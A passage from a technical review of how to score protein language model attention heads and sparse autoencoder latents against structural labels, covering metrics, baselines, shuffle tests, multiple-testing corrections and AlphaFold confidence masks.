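In the last row, an uninformative latent active on one residue in fifty passes the 0.5 cutoff. This can happen when a researcher tests only proteins that contain the domain, because the base rate is then much higher. Across all proteins, most Swiss-Prot domains cover too small a share of residues for this to happen.

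A related weakness is that a latent can score well by recognising a protein family. If a domain fills nearly the whole protein, activity at almost any position in the family's proteins gives high precision and full recall per domain, so the score gives little information about which residues the latent marks. Reporting recall per residue alongside recall per domain would reveal this, as would reporting the typical share of a domain that the latent covers.

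Parsan and colleagues' comparison of model sizes may partly reflect this effect. They used the same scoring on 476 concepts and dictionaries of 20,480 latents. The ranges cover two kinds of autoencoder.

| Kind of concept | Concepts tested | Matched, ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters | Matched, ESM-2 with 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193–195 | 50–72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19–20 | 10–13 |
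| Motifs | 37 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| All concepts | 476 | 233 | 72–95 |

The larger model matches many more concepts, but most of the gain is in domains, where one active residue is enough for full recall. The results show that its latents identify families much better. They are weaker evidence that the latents mark smaller structural elements better, since even the larger model matches at most 6 of 37 motifs.

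### Precision–recall area, correlation and probes

F1 needs a threshold, while the area under the precision–recall curve summarises all thresholds. To compute it, a researcher ranks residues by the latent's value and averages the precision measured at each labelled residue in the ranking. A random ranking scores the base rate. Here are three invented latents scored against helix, which covers 35% of residues. For simplicity, each latent is either on or off.

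| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision–recall area | AUROC | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Active on 30% of residues, mostly helix | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Active on 1% of residues, all helix | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.14 |

F1 ranks the always-active latent far above the narrow latent, which has perfect precision. The other three measures score the always-active latent at chance level, but they score the narrow latent barely higher. No single score is adequate for a latent that marks only a small part of a common label, so it is best to report both precision and recall.

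By contrast, AUROC can be misleadingly high when labels are rare. Unlabelled residues are so numerous that a latent can rank 95% of them below a typical labelled residue and still have mostly false positives among its top activations. Liu and colleagues measured both AUROC and overlap, the number of residues in both the latent's top activations and the annotation, divided by the number in either.

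| Label | AUROC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Disulfide bond | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Attached carbohydrate | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Metal binding | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Active site | 0.80 | 0.03 |

The carbohydrate latent has almost as high an AUROC as the disulfide latent, but its strongest activations mostly fall outside the annotated residues. The metal latent has a lower AUROC than the active-site latent but marks its sites far more accurately. For rare labels, precision–recall area or overlap is a better measure than AUROC.

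A linear probe on the full vector can find information that no single latent isolates. Suppose ten latents each mark a different tenth of all helix residues and nothing else. Each has an F1 of only 0.18, but a probe that adds them up could reach 1. If the probe scores well but the best single latent scores poorly, this suggests that the model spreads the label across several latents. If the probe also scores poorly, the layer probably doesn't hold the information in linear form.

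Probes can also help choose latents. *FoldSAE* (2025) fits helix-versus-rest and strand-versus-rest classifiers to the latents of a model that generates protein structures, then selects latents by their coefficients. It gives the rarer class more weight during fitting, which usually raises recall and lowers precision. The coefficients depend on each latent's scale, so normalisation matters here too. When several latents carry the same information, the classifier may split the weight among them or give most of it to one, so a useful latent can get a small coefficient.

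The fairest comparison is to fit separate classifiers to one latent, ten latents, all latents and the original vector, using the same proteins each time. The difference in performance between the one-latent and original-vector classifiers then shows how far the label is from having its own latent.

### Predicting the latent from the structure

The tests so far check whether an active latent implies a label. Setlur and colleagues test the reverse, whether the structure around a residue predicts that the latent is active there. A classifier can then combine many structural measurements to describe one latent, including a latent that fits no existing label. For one latent and one yes-or-no label, the reversal only swaps precision and recall, as Jedryszek and Crook point out, and F1 stays the same.

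The method has five steps:

1. Take up to 500 proteins in which the latent reaches its highest values, with their AlphaFold structures.
2. Label the top fifth of the latent's non-zero values as active. Weaker values and zeros are both negatives.
3. Describe each residue by 44 measurements, mostly of the 21-residue window around it.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the latent is active. The classifier adds up 80 small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
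5. Compute the precision–recall area.

Most of the measurements describe the path of the Cα atoms, including how sharply it bends, how much it twists and how flat it is. One is the straight-line distance between the ends of the window divided by the length of the path between them. This ratio is about 0.4 for an ideal helix and almost 0.9 for a strand. Other measurements are counts of neighbours outside the window. The five non-geometric measurements are the shares of the window's residues that belong to amino-acid groups such as charged or aromatic.

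Setlur and colleagues tested significance against the 100 shuffles mentioned in the first section, correcting for the number of latents. They then measured how strong the predictions were on 10,000 new proteins.

| Layer of the smallest ESM-2 | Latents significant for geometry | Of these, area above 0.6 | Approximate number above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 1.58% | 137 |
| 4 | 92.8% | 6.05% | 575 |
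| 6 | 94.5% | 1.63% | 158 |

At layer 4, nearly every latent is significant, but structure predicts only about 6% of all latents well. Of the significant latents, 12% have areas between 0.3 and 0.6, and 82% have areas below 0.3.

Much of this gap arises because a latent's association with a label can be statistically significant but weak. Latents are active on about 1% of residues, and the median area for shuffled positions was 0.007. With thousands of residues per latent, an area of 0.05, seven times that median, would easily exceed the shuffled values. But a classifier with an area that small is wrong about most of the residues it flags.

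The correction for multiple tests is also lenient when most latents pass. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 by the usual formula. When 9,500 of 10,240 latents are significant, the p-value cutoff is about 0.046, so a latent can pass even if three of its 100 shuffles scored at least as well as the real data. Results for other properties also suggest that significance is easy to reach. At layer 4, 79.2% of latents are significant for position along the chain, using labels such as "first ten residues", and 77.6% are significant for a short sequence motif.

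The definition of "active" probably contributes too. If geometry predicted perfectly where a latent is non-zero but gave no information about its strength there, precision would be 0.2 throughout the ranking, because only a fifth of the non-zero residues count as active. The area under the curve would also be 0.2, which would put the latent in the lowest band. Rescoring with every non-zero value counted as active would show how many of the weak latents fit this description.

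Coverage is therefore a poor summary of how structural a layer is. It ranks layer 6 first, although layer 4 has almost four times as many latents above 0.6. For the latents above 0.3, Setlur and colleagues report that the classifiers relied mainly on geometry rather than the amino-acid shares. Sequence could still be the underlying cause, because geometry and sequence are correlated and the five shares don't describe the amino acid at the central position.

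They also used the classifiers to separate latents with the same InterPro label, such as the four histidine kinase latents described earlier. They compared which measurements each classifier relied on and called two latents distinguishable if the cosine similarity of these profiles was below 0.5. At layer 4, 77.5% met this test. Several of the 44 measurements overlap, so two classifiers trained on different proteins for the same latent could also differ this much. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens.

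Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, align the structures around the residues where a latent is active in different proteins and check whether the shapes agree. This requires no labels or classifier. Of 10,240 latents, 615 were consistently active on similar shapes in metagenomic proteins, which come from DNA in environmental samples and often have no annotation. Setlur and colleagues also ran their classifiers on metagenomic proteins, and 376 latents at layer 4 had a median area above 0.5. The criteria differ, but in both tests only a few per cent of latents were active on a consistent shape outside well-studied proteins. A latent that responds to one protein family can pass either test, because related proteins usually share a fold.

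### Testing a latent against contacts

A contact labels a pair of residues, but a latent has only one value per residue. The simplest solution is to turn the contacts into a residue label, such as the number of long-range contacts each residue has. Scoring the latent against this count shows whether it tends to activate at crowded positions, which is close to a test of burial.

A more direct test scores each residue pair by the product of its two activations, aᵢ · aⱼ, and ranks the pairs as for an attention head. Suppose a latent is active on residues 12 to 14 and 48 to 50, which form two touching strands. Six of the 15 active pairs lie within a single strand, and the separation filter removes them. If seven of the remaining nine are contacts, precision is 0.78. But all nine pairs come from the same two strands, so they count as one piece of evidence. The test needs many proteins, and a baseline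 of other pairs with the same separation and similar burial.

The product has a built-in limit because a latent's values don't show which residues belong together. In a sheet of four strands side by side, only three of the six possible pairs of strands are neighbours. Even if a latent marks every strand residue perfectly, half its score will go to pairs of strands that don't touch.

Two latents could mark opposite sides of a contact, which a researcher could test with the product aᵢ · bⱼ. A dictionary of 10,240 latents has 52 million pairs, so this test is practical only for a short list chosen using other proteins.

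Some labels imply a partner residue, which makes them easier to check. Liu and colleagues applied their disulfide latent to human proteins without functional annotation. It flagged 1,121 cysteines in 201 proteins, and 594 of them (53%) had another cysteine within 6.5 ångström, measured between Cβ atoms. The distances come from structures predicted by ESMFold, so they test whether the latent agrees with the predicted fold but can't confirm that the bond exists.

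Setlur and colleagues instead changed a latent and watched the contact map that ESM-2 predicts. The activity of latent 373 in layer 4 depends mainly on how far apart in the sequence a residue's neighbours are. In 20 proteins, they reduced this activity to zero in 11 steps, and the predicted contacts changed steadily with the size of the reduction. The direction of the change is unclear, because they write in the text that contacts 13 to 48 positions apart became less likely but describe an increase at 25 to 48 in a figure caption. In a larger test of 200 latents and 947 proteins, a significant proportion of removals shifted the relevant contact measurement more than removing control latents of similar sparsity did. Unlike a correlation with known contacts, these results link the latents to the contacts ESM-2 predicts.

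### Whether reconstructions keep the contacts

Parsan and colleagues tested the whole dictionary at once by replacing ESM-2's last-layer vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions. They then computed the Categorical Jacobian and measured long-range P@L/2 on 50 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' set. The reconstructions' scores on each protein closely followed those of the original vectors. The 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 8-million-parameter model both before and after reconstruction.

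Together, the latents therefore keep most of the information that the predicted contacts depend on. This test is fairly easy, because the reconstruction enters the model after all the attention layers have run, and only the step that predicts amino acids remains. A reconstruction placed halfway through the network would also have to preserve the information that the later attention layers use.

A second test used ESMFold, which normally draws on all of ESM-2's layers. Parsan and colleagues removed every layer except the last and compared the predicted backbones with experimental structures from CASP14:

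| Input to ESMFold | Average deviation from experiment (ångström) |
|---|---|
| All layers | 3.1 |
| Last layer only | 2.9 |
| Reconstruction of the last layer | 3.2 |
| No ESM-2 vectors | 15.1 |

Between 8 and 32 active latents per residue were enough for a reasonable structure. These averages cover 17 of 34 targets, because Parsan and colleagues left out proteins longer than 700 residues and those that ESMFold predicted badly even before reconstruction. On these 17 targets, where ESMFold already worked, the reconstruction did little damage to the predictions.

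Neither test identifies which latents carry the contact information. A natural next step would be to remove latents in groups, starting with those that score best against structural labels, and measure how quickly contact precision falls. If removing the best-scoring latents lowered precision no more than removing others of equal activity, we would learn little from their labels about how the model represents contacts.

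### Latents in ESMFold's trunk

Some networks have a separate vector for every pair of residues, so residue values don't have to be turned into pair scores. ESMFold's trunk has 48 blocks, and each updates one vector of 1,024 numbers per residue and one of 128 numbers per pair. Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders on both kinds of vector at five depths, with 16 active latents at a time. *PairSAE* (2026) applies the same idea to co-folding models, which predict the joint structure of several molecules.

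The section on secondary structure reported that trunk latents add almost nothing to ESM-2's vectors for strand or burial, but a lot for strand pairing. The same division holds for other labels:

| Label | Unit | AUROC, ESM-2 alone | With trunk latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Pair | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Metal binding | Residue | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Active site | Residue | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Ligand binding | Residue | 0.923 | 0.924 |

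For residue pairs, the ESM-2 probe received both residues' vectors and their entry-by-entry product. It did not use attention, so its score of 0.636 understates the contact information in ESM-2.

A linear regression on pair latents explained 69% of the variance in Cα distance on new proteins, slightly more than the 67% for the original pair vectors. The same kind of regression on ESM-2's last layer did worse than always guessing the average distance. Sequence separation, the distance between two residues along the chain, explained only 3% on its own, so the pair latents encode more than that.

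One of the pair tests also rules out distance as a shortcut. Among strands already side by side, parallel and antiparallel pairs differ by only 0.05 ångström in average distance, and distance alone gave an AUROC of 0.511. Pair latents reached 0.965, compared with 0.862 for ESM-2's vectors.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether the names that a language model had given to pair latents matched what those latents predict. They fitted one probe to all latents with "strand" or "sheet" in the name and another to all those named after helices:

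| Latents used | AUROC for strand pairing | AUROC for helix contacts (i, i + 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Named for strands or sheets | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| Named for helices | 0.737 | 0.989 |
| Random group of the same size | 0.675 | 0.665 |

Each group scores highest on its own relation, which is good evidence for the names as a whole but doesn't verify any individual latent. The strand group's 0.839 on helix contacts shows how much signal two relations can share, so a high score on one label needs to be compared with the score on a second label.

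The burial signal rises through the blocks, and Liu and colleagues infer from this that the trunk computes burial. Their comparison with ESM-2 doesn't support this inference, because trunk latents added nothing for burial. The trunk may make burial easier to read without adding information about it.

The trunk's scores are mainly useful as a reference for models trained only on sequences, because they show how high structural scores can go when a network has learned from coordinates.

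## Controls that a high score must beat

A head or latent can score well against structural labels without encoding information about the fold. The score may instead reflect amino acid identity, position in the chain, or the tendency of neighbouring residues to share labels. A search over thousands of latents will also turn up some good matches by chance. Each of these explanations needs its own control, because a score that beats one control can still fail the others.

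### Amino-acid identity

The simplest rival to a latent is a table of 20 numbers:

1. On one set of proteins, compute the share of residues of each amino-acid type that have the label.
2. On the test proteins, give every residue the share for its type.
3. Score these values like the latent, with the same measure and the same masked residues.

A latent's score should be compared with the score expected from its amino-acid preferences alone. If the latent scores no higher, those preferences are enough to explain its match. For precision, the expected score is the average, over the latent's active residues, of the fraction of each residue's amino-acid type that has the structure. Suppose strands cover 22% of an invented test set, but 45% of its valines and 42% of its isoleucines. A latent active on 60 valines and 40 isoleucines has an expected precision of 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 42%, or about 44%.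 If its actual precision is 45%, it scores about twice the base rate but is barely more precise than a detector of those two amino acids.

A stronger control uses the surrounding sequence. A logistic regression can predict the label from the 15 residues around each position, with 20 yes-or-no inputs per residue. Setlur and colleagues instead predict the latent. They take 15-residue windows around its three strongest activations in each of up to 60 proteins, search the windows for a shared motif, and score every residue by how well its surroundings match the motif. If the motif predicts the latent as well as backbone geometry does, the latent's description need not mention structure. With long windows and plenty of data, a sequence baseline becomes a secondary-structure predictor, so a latent scoring below it shows only that local sequence is sufficient to predict the label.

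Scoring within one amino-acid type is the strictest control for a residue's own identity. For example, it compares binding cysteines with other cysteines, a comparison missing from the evaluation of attention head 11-6. It's best to compute the score for each type separately, leave out types with only a handful of labelled residues, and average the rest. This doesn't control for neighbouring residues, so a latent that detects "any residue two places after a proline" would still pass if that pattern correlated with the label.

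### Position in the chain

Chain ends are often flexible and exposed, and signal peptides, which direct proteins out of the cell, are at the start of the chain. A latent active near the start of every protein can therefore match several labels. Setlur and colleagues check for this with 22 position labels, including the first or last 5, 10 or 20 residues, each tenth of the chain and each third. A researcher can score these position labels against a structural label and use the highest score as the baseline.

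The score of a baseline that uses only residue position depends on the choice of test proteins. Suppose signal peptides are 22 residues long and a predictor marks the first 20 residues of every protein. If 15% of the test proteins have a signal peptide, the predictor's F1 is 0.26. If all of them do, its F1 is 0.95. The latent and the position baseline need to be tested on the same proteins, including some without the label.

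### Chain proximity and burial

The section on contact maps compared a head's score with the contact rate at the separations it favours, and resampling turns that comparison into a test. For each of the head's top pairs, the researcher draws a random pair from the same protein with the same sequence separation, then counts the contacts among the drawn pairs. This is repeated 1,000 times, and the head fails if its count is typical of the draws. In that section's example, 20 of a head's 200 strong weights fell on contacts, and the contact rate at matched separations was 3.6%. Random draws would therefore average 7.2 contacts and almost never reach 20.

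Shuffling a head's attention weights, as Vig and colleagues did, doesn't test whether a high score comes from a preference for a certain separation, because shuffling also destroys that preference. In the report's invented protein, the head that always attended 6 to 11 positions away would score about 5%, compared with 1.3% for its shuffled version.

Sequence separation also affects AUROC. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) fine-tuned a general chat model, Qwen3-8B, to predict protein structures from ESMC's residue vectors. They scored Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads by AUROC on residue pairs at least six positions apart, using 24 protein chains held out of training. In a version trained only to fold, 39 heads scored above 0.85. With the fine-tuned weights switched off, the best head reached 0.67.

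The AUROC of 0.67 is weak evidence that the chat model could already find contacts, because ranking pairs in the invented protein only by separation (6 to 11 residues apart first, then 12 to 23, then the rest) gives 0.65. The scores above 0.85 are much harder to explain by separation alone.

Scores also need a control for burial. When RumiFold predicted an enzyme's function, its attention separated annotated active sites from other residues only about as well as burial did. In 369 enzymes, residues whose mutation abolishes activity were at the 89th percentile of attention within their protein, but residues whose mutation has no reported effect were also high, at the 70th.

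In another experiment, Lu and colleagues controlled for both burial and sequence distance. They hid about seven residues that were close to the active site in space but far from it along the chain, and the model's written answer changed for 16% of proteins. When they instead hid residues that had similar burial and sequence distance but were far from the site in space, the answer changed for 3%. Scores for heads and latents can use the same kind of matching.

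### Untrained models and random dictionaries

Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix and bias vector of the smallest ESM-2, computed new vectors for the same proteins, and trained new autoencoders on them. These autoencoders had hundreds of latents for single amino acids but none for Swiss-Prot concepts. Latents can match amino acids without a trained language model, because a shuffled input table still gives each amino acid its own vector. Simon and Zou tried 20 training settings per layer for the real model and only 6 for the shuffled one, which gave the real model more chances but is unlikely to explain a difference between 143 concepts and none.

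Lu and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the vectors that RumiFold stores for each residue. Their baseline kept the trained language model but used an untrained dictionary of the same size. A latent received a label only if it predicted that label on new proteins better than the untrained dictionary did. By this rule, 13.7% of the trained latents received a label, compared with 1.1% of the untrained ones. If chance matches are equally common in both, they make up about 8% of the labelled trained latents.

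An autoencoder trained on RumiFold's ESMC input had labels for 21.3% of its latents, so the 13.7% for RumiFold doesn't measure what it learned by folding. Most labelled latents detect a protein family or domain, and only about one in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone. However, more active-site concepts have their own latent in RumiFold (19 of 69) than in ESMC (7).

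| Baseline | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ESM-2 weights (Simon and Zou) | Architecture, the set of values in each matrix, proteins, autoencoder training | What the language model learned |
| Fine-tuned weights switched off (Lu and colleagues) | The chat model and its protein input | What fine-tuning added |
| Untrained dictionary (Lu and colleagues) | Dictionary size | What the autoencoder learned |
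| Frozen random encoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Language model; the decoder and activation thresholds still learn | Learned choice of where each latent is active |
| Frozen random decoder (Korznikov and colleagues) | Language model; the encoder still learns | Learned directions |

The last two rows come from work on text models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders with random parts did almost as well as fully trained ones. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.72. For tests against residue labels, the frozen encoder is the better baseline, because the encoder determines where a latent is active and can still learn the label if only the decoder is frozen. RumiFold's gap between 13.7% and 1.1% is much wider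 than the gaps in text models, which suggests that protein annotations are harder to match by chance, though the models and baselines differ.

These controls are needed even when reconstruction is good. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. With realistic feature frequencies, three of four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A reconstruction that preserves predicted contacts, as in Parsan and colleagues' test, is therefore weak evidence about individual latents.

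Scores from trained and untrained models aren't always comparable. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders on text models, found that autoencoders on a trained model did better than those on an untrained model on most measures that use labels. The untrained model scored higher on one measure, how much changing latents shifts a probe's accuracy, possibly because its probes were much less accurate to begin with. Simon and Zou's comparison avoids this problem by using F1 against fixed labels.

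An untrained model may also give no score. Vig and colleagues tested one model with random weights and another trained on shuffled sequences, and neither produced an attention weight above their threshold of 0.3. Ranking pairs instead of applying a threshold avoids this, since every head has L highest-ranked pairs.

### Shuffles that keep runs together

A permutation null measures how often shuffled activations score as well as the real ones. Setlur and colleagues shuffle active residues independently, which breaks up runs of neighbouring active residues. Helices and strands are also runs of neighbouring residues, so a run of active residues will fall entirely inside or entirely outside a helix much more often than scattered residues would.

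Suppose a protein of 40 residues has one helix, at positions 11 to 20, and a latent is active on positions 13 to 17:

| Null model | Placements with all five residues in the helix | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle residues independently | 252 of 658,008 | 0.0004 |
| Shift the whole pattern round the chain | 6 of 40 | 0.15 |
| Move the run as one block, without wrapping | 6 of 36 | 0.17 |

The first two nulls both place an average of 1.25 active residues in the helix. They differ only in spread, which independent shuffling makes far too narrow. Random shifts match this latent in one protein with a probability of 0.15, so one protein is weak evidence. If the latent does the same in four unrelated proteins of this kind, the probability that random shifts would match it in all four is 0.15⁴, or about 0.0005.

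To run the shift test on real data:

1. Draw a random offset for each protein.
2. Move the activations along by that offset, wrapping round at the end. Leave the labels and the mask for unresolved residues in place.
3. Recompute the score over all proteins.
4. Repeat 999 times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shifted scores at least as high as the real one) / 1,000.

Shifts work poorly on proteins built from repeated units, because moving the activations by one unit can reproduce the match. Block permutation, which cuts the activations into runs and gaps and shuffles their order, handles these proteins better. For an attention head, shifting both positions of every pair by the same offset preserves sequence separation and keeps neighbouring pairs together, provided the researcher drops pairs that wrap round the end. None of these nulls controls for amino-acid type, because a shift also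 moves a valine detector's activations off the valines.

Independent shuffling probably contributes to the very high coverage that Setlur and colleagues report. Their geometric measurements are also smooth along the chain, because the windows of two neighbouring residues share 20 of their 21 positions. The problem is smaller for latents that are active on isolated residues, so checking the typical length of a latent's active runs first is useful.

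Shuffling also shows the score expected by chance, which can be high. When Setlur and colleagues tested labels that apply to whole proteins, the median F1 after shuffling was about 0.5.

### InterPLM's spatial clustering test

Simon and Zou looked for latents that are active on residues close together in the fold. For each protein, they found the residue where the latent was most active and computed the latent's mean activation within two positions of it along the chain and within 6 ångström of it in the AlphaFold structure. They compared both means with the average of five random permutations per protein, using a paired t-test over up to 100 proteins, and applied a Bonferroni correction to the spatial result.

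The description of the test doesn't mention excluding chain neighbours from the 6 ångström set. This matters a lot in a helix. If the distances are between Cα atoms, a residue in the middle of an ideal helix has six others within 6 ångström, all at most three positions away along the chain. Neighbouring helices usually pack too far apart to add any. In a β-sheet, the set would also include residues from adjacent strands, so there the test does depend on the fold.

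Suppose a latent equals 1 on seven consecutive helix residues of a 200-residue protein and 0 elsewhere. Its mean activation around the middle residue is 1, while a random permutation gives about 0.03. The latent would pass as spatially clustered even though it only marks a stretch of sequence. The permutations also break up runs, which makes the test even easier to pass.

Choosing the most active residue as the centre could add another bias. If that residue counts towards the average, a latent active on a single residue would also appear clustered.

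Simon and Zou colour each latent that passes according to the ratio of its spatial effect to its sequential effect. A high ratio is better evidence of spatial clustering than the p-value, because a latent that marks only a run of consecutive residues should have large effects of both kinds. A cleaner test would average only over residues at least six positions from the centre along the sequence, perhaps within 8 ångström so that enough remain, and compare the result with those from circular shifts. The latent in the example would score 0 on this test.

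### The best of 10,240 latents

Suppose a latent carries no structural information and is active on one residue in each of ten proteins. For a label that covers 20% of residues, the latent has about a 1 in 12,800 chance of reaching a precision of 0.8 or more. Among 10,240 such latents, there is a better than even chance that at least one reaches that precision. With 433 labels of the same frequency, about 345 latent-label pairs would be expected to reach it by chance.

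Testing the selected pairs on new proteins removes nearly all of these chance matches. Each has the same small probability of scoring well again, so we would expect only about 0.03 of the 345 to pass twice. Simon and Zou apply this rule by counting only pairs that exceed an F1 of 0.5 on both halves of their data. Testing on new proteins protects only against luck, because a latent that matches a label through amino-acid type will do so again on those proteins.

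When there are too few proteins to split, a researcher can correct the p-values instead. Bonferroni divides the significance level by the number of tests, m, which limits the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one, at rank k, that is no larger than 0.05 × k / m. It accepts that test and all those ranked above it, which limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted tests to 5%. Here are five invented tests:

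| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Two of them pass the Bonferroni correction and four pass Benjamini–Hochberg. Bonferroni suits a claim about a particular latent, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of candidates for further testing.

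Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections both need enough shuffles. For 10,240 latents, the Bonferroni cutoff is about 0.000005, which takes at least 204,799 shuffles per latent to reach. With Setlur and colleagues' 100 shuffles, Benjamini–Hochberg can accept the smallest possible p-value only if at least 2,028 latents pass together, so a single structural latent in an otherwise uninformative dictionary could never pass. They also corrected each kind of annotation separately and counted a latent as annotated if any kind passed, so the 5% limit on false discoveries doesn't apply to their combined total.

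Comparing real scores with the best shuffled scores is often easier. In each shuffle, the researcher applies the same offset to every latent in a protein, repeats the whole search over latents, labels and thresholds, and records the highest score. A real latent counts as significant if its score beats the highest score from at least 95% of the shuffles. This accounts for the search and needs only about 1,000 shuffles in total. Common labels reach higher F1 scores by chance, so if labels differ greatly in frequency, it is better to do this for each label separately and then correct for the number of labels.

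A shuffle test should also refit any model for each shuffle. Setlur and colleagues kept their classifiers fixed in the main test, then retrained them for every shuffle at layer 4 as a check. Retraining lowered the number of significant latents by only about 0.3%.

### Proteins as the unit of evidence

Residues in one protein share a fold and an evolutionary history, and neighboring residues often have the same label, so a thousand residues from one protein provide far less evidence than a thousand from different proteins. Vig and colleagues' significance test does not account for this, because it treats each strong attention weight as an independent observation.

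Suppose a head has an average precision of 0.45 on 30 proteins, with 100 ranked pairs in each and a standard deviation of 0.15 between proteins. The 95% confidence interval is ±0.02 if all 3,000 pairs are treated as independent, but ±0.05 if only the proteins are, and the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty.

A bootstrap over proteins gives a confidence interval for any score. The researcher draws as many proteins as the test set contains, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. If the test set contains closely related proteins, the researcher should draw whole clusters instead of single proteins. To compare two heads or models, the researcher scores both on the same draws and takes the difference for each draw.

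Lu and colleagues compared residue probes on RumiFold's vectors and on ESMC's in this way. RumiFold's structure-only version did better on 8 of 17 tasks and worse on 2. The other 7 showed no clear difference, though some of them would have looked like wins without the intervals.

### What to report

At a minimum, a structural score should come with:

- the exact definition of the label, the base rate, and the share of residues or pairs with unknown labels
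- the scores of the amino-acid and position baselines on the same proteins, and for pairs, the separation-matched rate
- the score within single amino-acid types, if the label favours some of them
- the score of an untrained or shuffled model, and what that baseline leaves unchanged
- the kind of shuffle, the number of shuffles, and whether each one repeats the search
- the number of heads or latents, labels, thresholds, layers and training settings tried
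- the sequence identity allowed between the proteins used for selection and for testing, and any known pretraining overlap
- precision and recall separately for latents, with the number of proteins in which the latent is active
- a confidence interval from resampling proteins.

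## Predicted structures as ground truth

Many tests of protein language models take their labels from AlphaFold DB instead of the PDB. Simon and Zou's clustering test and the geometric classifiers of Setlur and colleagues both did this. AlphaFold also learned from natural sequences, so a latent can match its structures either because both networks' predictions are correct or because they contain the same error.

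### Why researchers use AlphaFold DB

The main reason to use predicted structures is that the PDB has structures for only a tiny share of the proteins in AlphaFold DB. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) found that experimental structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins, while AlphaFold predicted 58% with confidence.

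Predicted structures also save most of the alignment work. Each entry is one complete chain with the same numbering as its UniProt sequence, without gaps, expression tags or insertion codes. The numbering matches only if the UniProt sequence hasn't changed since the prediction. Of the 631 outdated human entries that Tsitsa and colleagues found, 295 had a different length from the current sequence. In one of them, the zinc transporter ZNT2, UniProt had inserted about 50 residues near position 100, so every later label would be about 50 positions off. The 2025 update of AlphaFold DB fixed such entries, but resources that copied the older models may still contain the outdated versions. The amino-acid check described earlier catches these mismatches.

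Crystallographers leave out residues they can't see, but AlphaFold gives coordinates to every residue, including those with no fixed position. The researcher therefore has to use AlphaFold's confidence scores to decide which labels to mask.

### What pLDDT estimates

pLDDT is a prediction of another score, the local distance difference test (LDDT), which compares a predicted structure with an experimental one. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes the calculation. For one residue, using Cα atoms:

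1. Find all residues within a set radius of it in the experimental structure, usually 15 ångström.
2. Compute the share of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5 ångström.
3. Repeat for 1, 2 and 4 ångström, and average the four shares.

Suppose a residue has 40 other residues within the radius. The prediction reproduces 20 of the 40 distances to within 0.5 ångström, 30 to within 1, 36 to within 2 and all 40 to within 4. The LDDT is (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.90 + 1.00) / 4 ≈ 0.79, or 79 on a scale of 0 to 100.

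A small part of AlphaFold was trained to predict this score from the network's internal vector for each residue. Its prediction, called pLDDT, can be computed for proteins without an experimental structure. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues checked pLDDT on 2.8 million residues from structures released after the training data. Residues with a pLDDT of 90 had an average LDDT of about 89, and those with a pLDDT of 50 averaged about 50. The correlation was 0.73, so pLDDT can still be well off for a single residue.

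| pLDDT | Usual name | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | Very high | Accurate backbone; about 80% of side chains start in the right direction |
| 70 to 90 | High | Backbone generally correct |
| 50 to 70 | Low | Coordinates unreliable |
| Below 50 | Very low | Often a region with no fixed structure |

Low pLDDT is a fairly good predictor of disorder, with an AUROC of 0.897 on a standard benchmark. A researcher testing a latent for disorder could therefore use low pLDDT as the label instead of masking those residues. However, some low-confidence regions take a fixed shape when they bind another protein.

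### What predicted aligned error estimates

pLDDT reflects local accuracy only, as *Fold or flop* stresses. Two domains can both have a pLDDT above 90 even if AlphaFold has placed them at the wrong angle to each other.

Predicted aligned error (PAE) helps identify residue pairs whose contact labels may be unreliable. For residues i and j, it estimates how far residue i would be from its true position, in ångström, if the predicted and true structures were superimposed at residue j. AlphaFold DB supplies these values as an L × L matrix for a protein of L residues. The matrix isn't symmetric, so it is safer to use the larger of a pair's two values. Pairs above a chosen cutoff are labelled unknown. There is no official cutoff, but 5 ångström is common. If a protein had two well-predicted domains, with a PAE of 3 ångström within each domain and 20 between them, pairs within a domain would keep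 their labels and pairs between the domains would become unknown.

These masks are reasonable starting points:

| Label | pLDDT | PAE |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | At least 70 at the residue and, in a strand, at its partner | At most 5 between paired strands |
| Accessibility | At least 70 at the residue and everything around it | At most 5 between the residue and whatever covers it |
| Contact | At least 70 at both residues | At most 5 in both directions |
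| Pocket | At least 90 at every residue that lines it | At most 5 among those residues |

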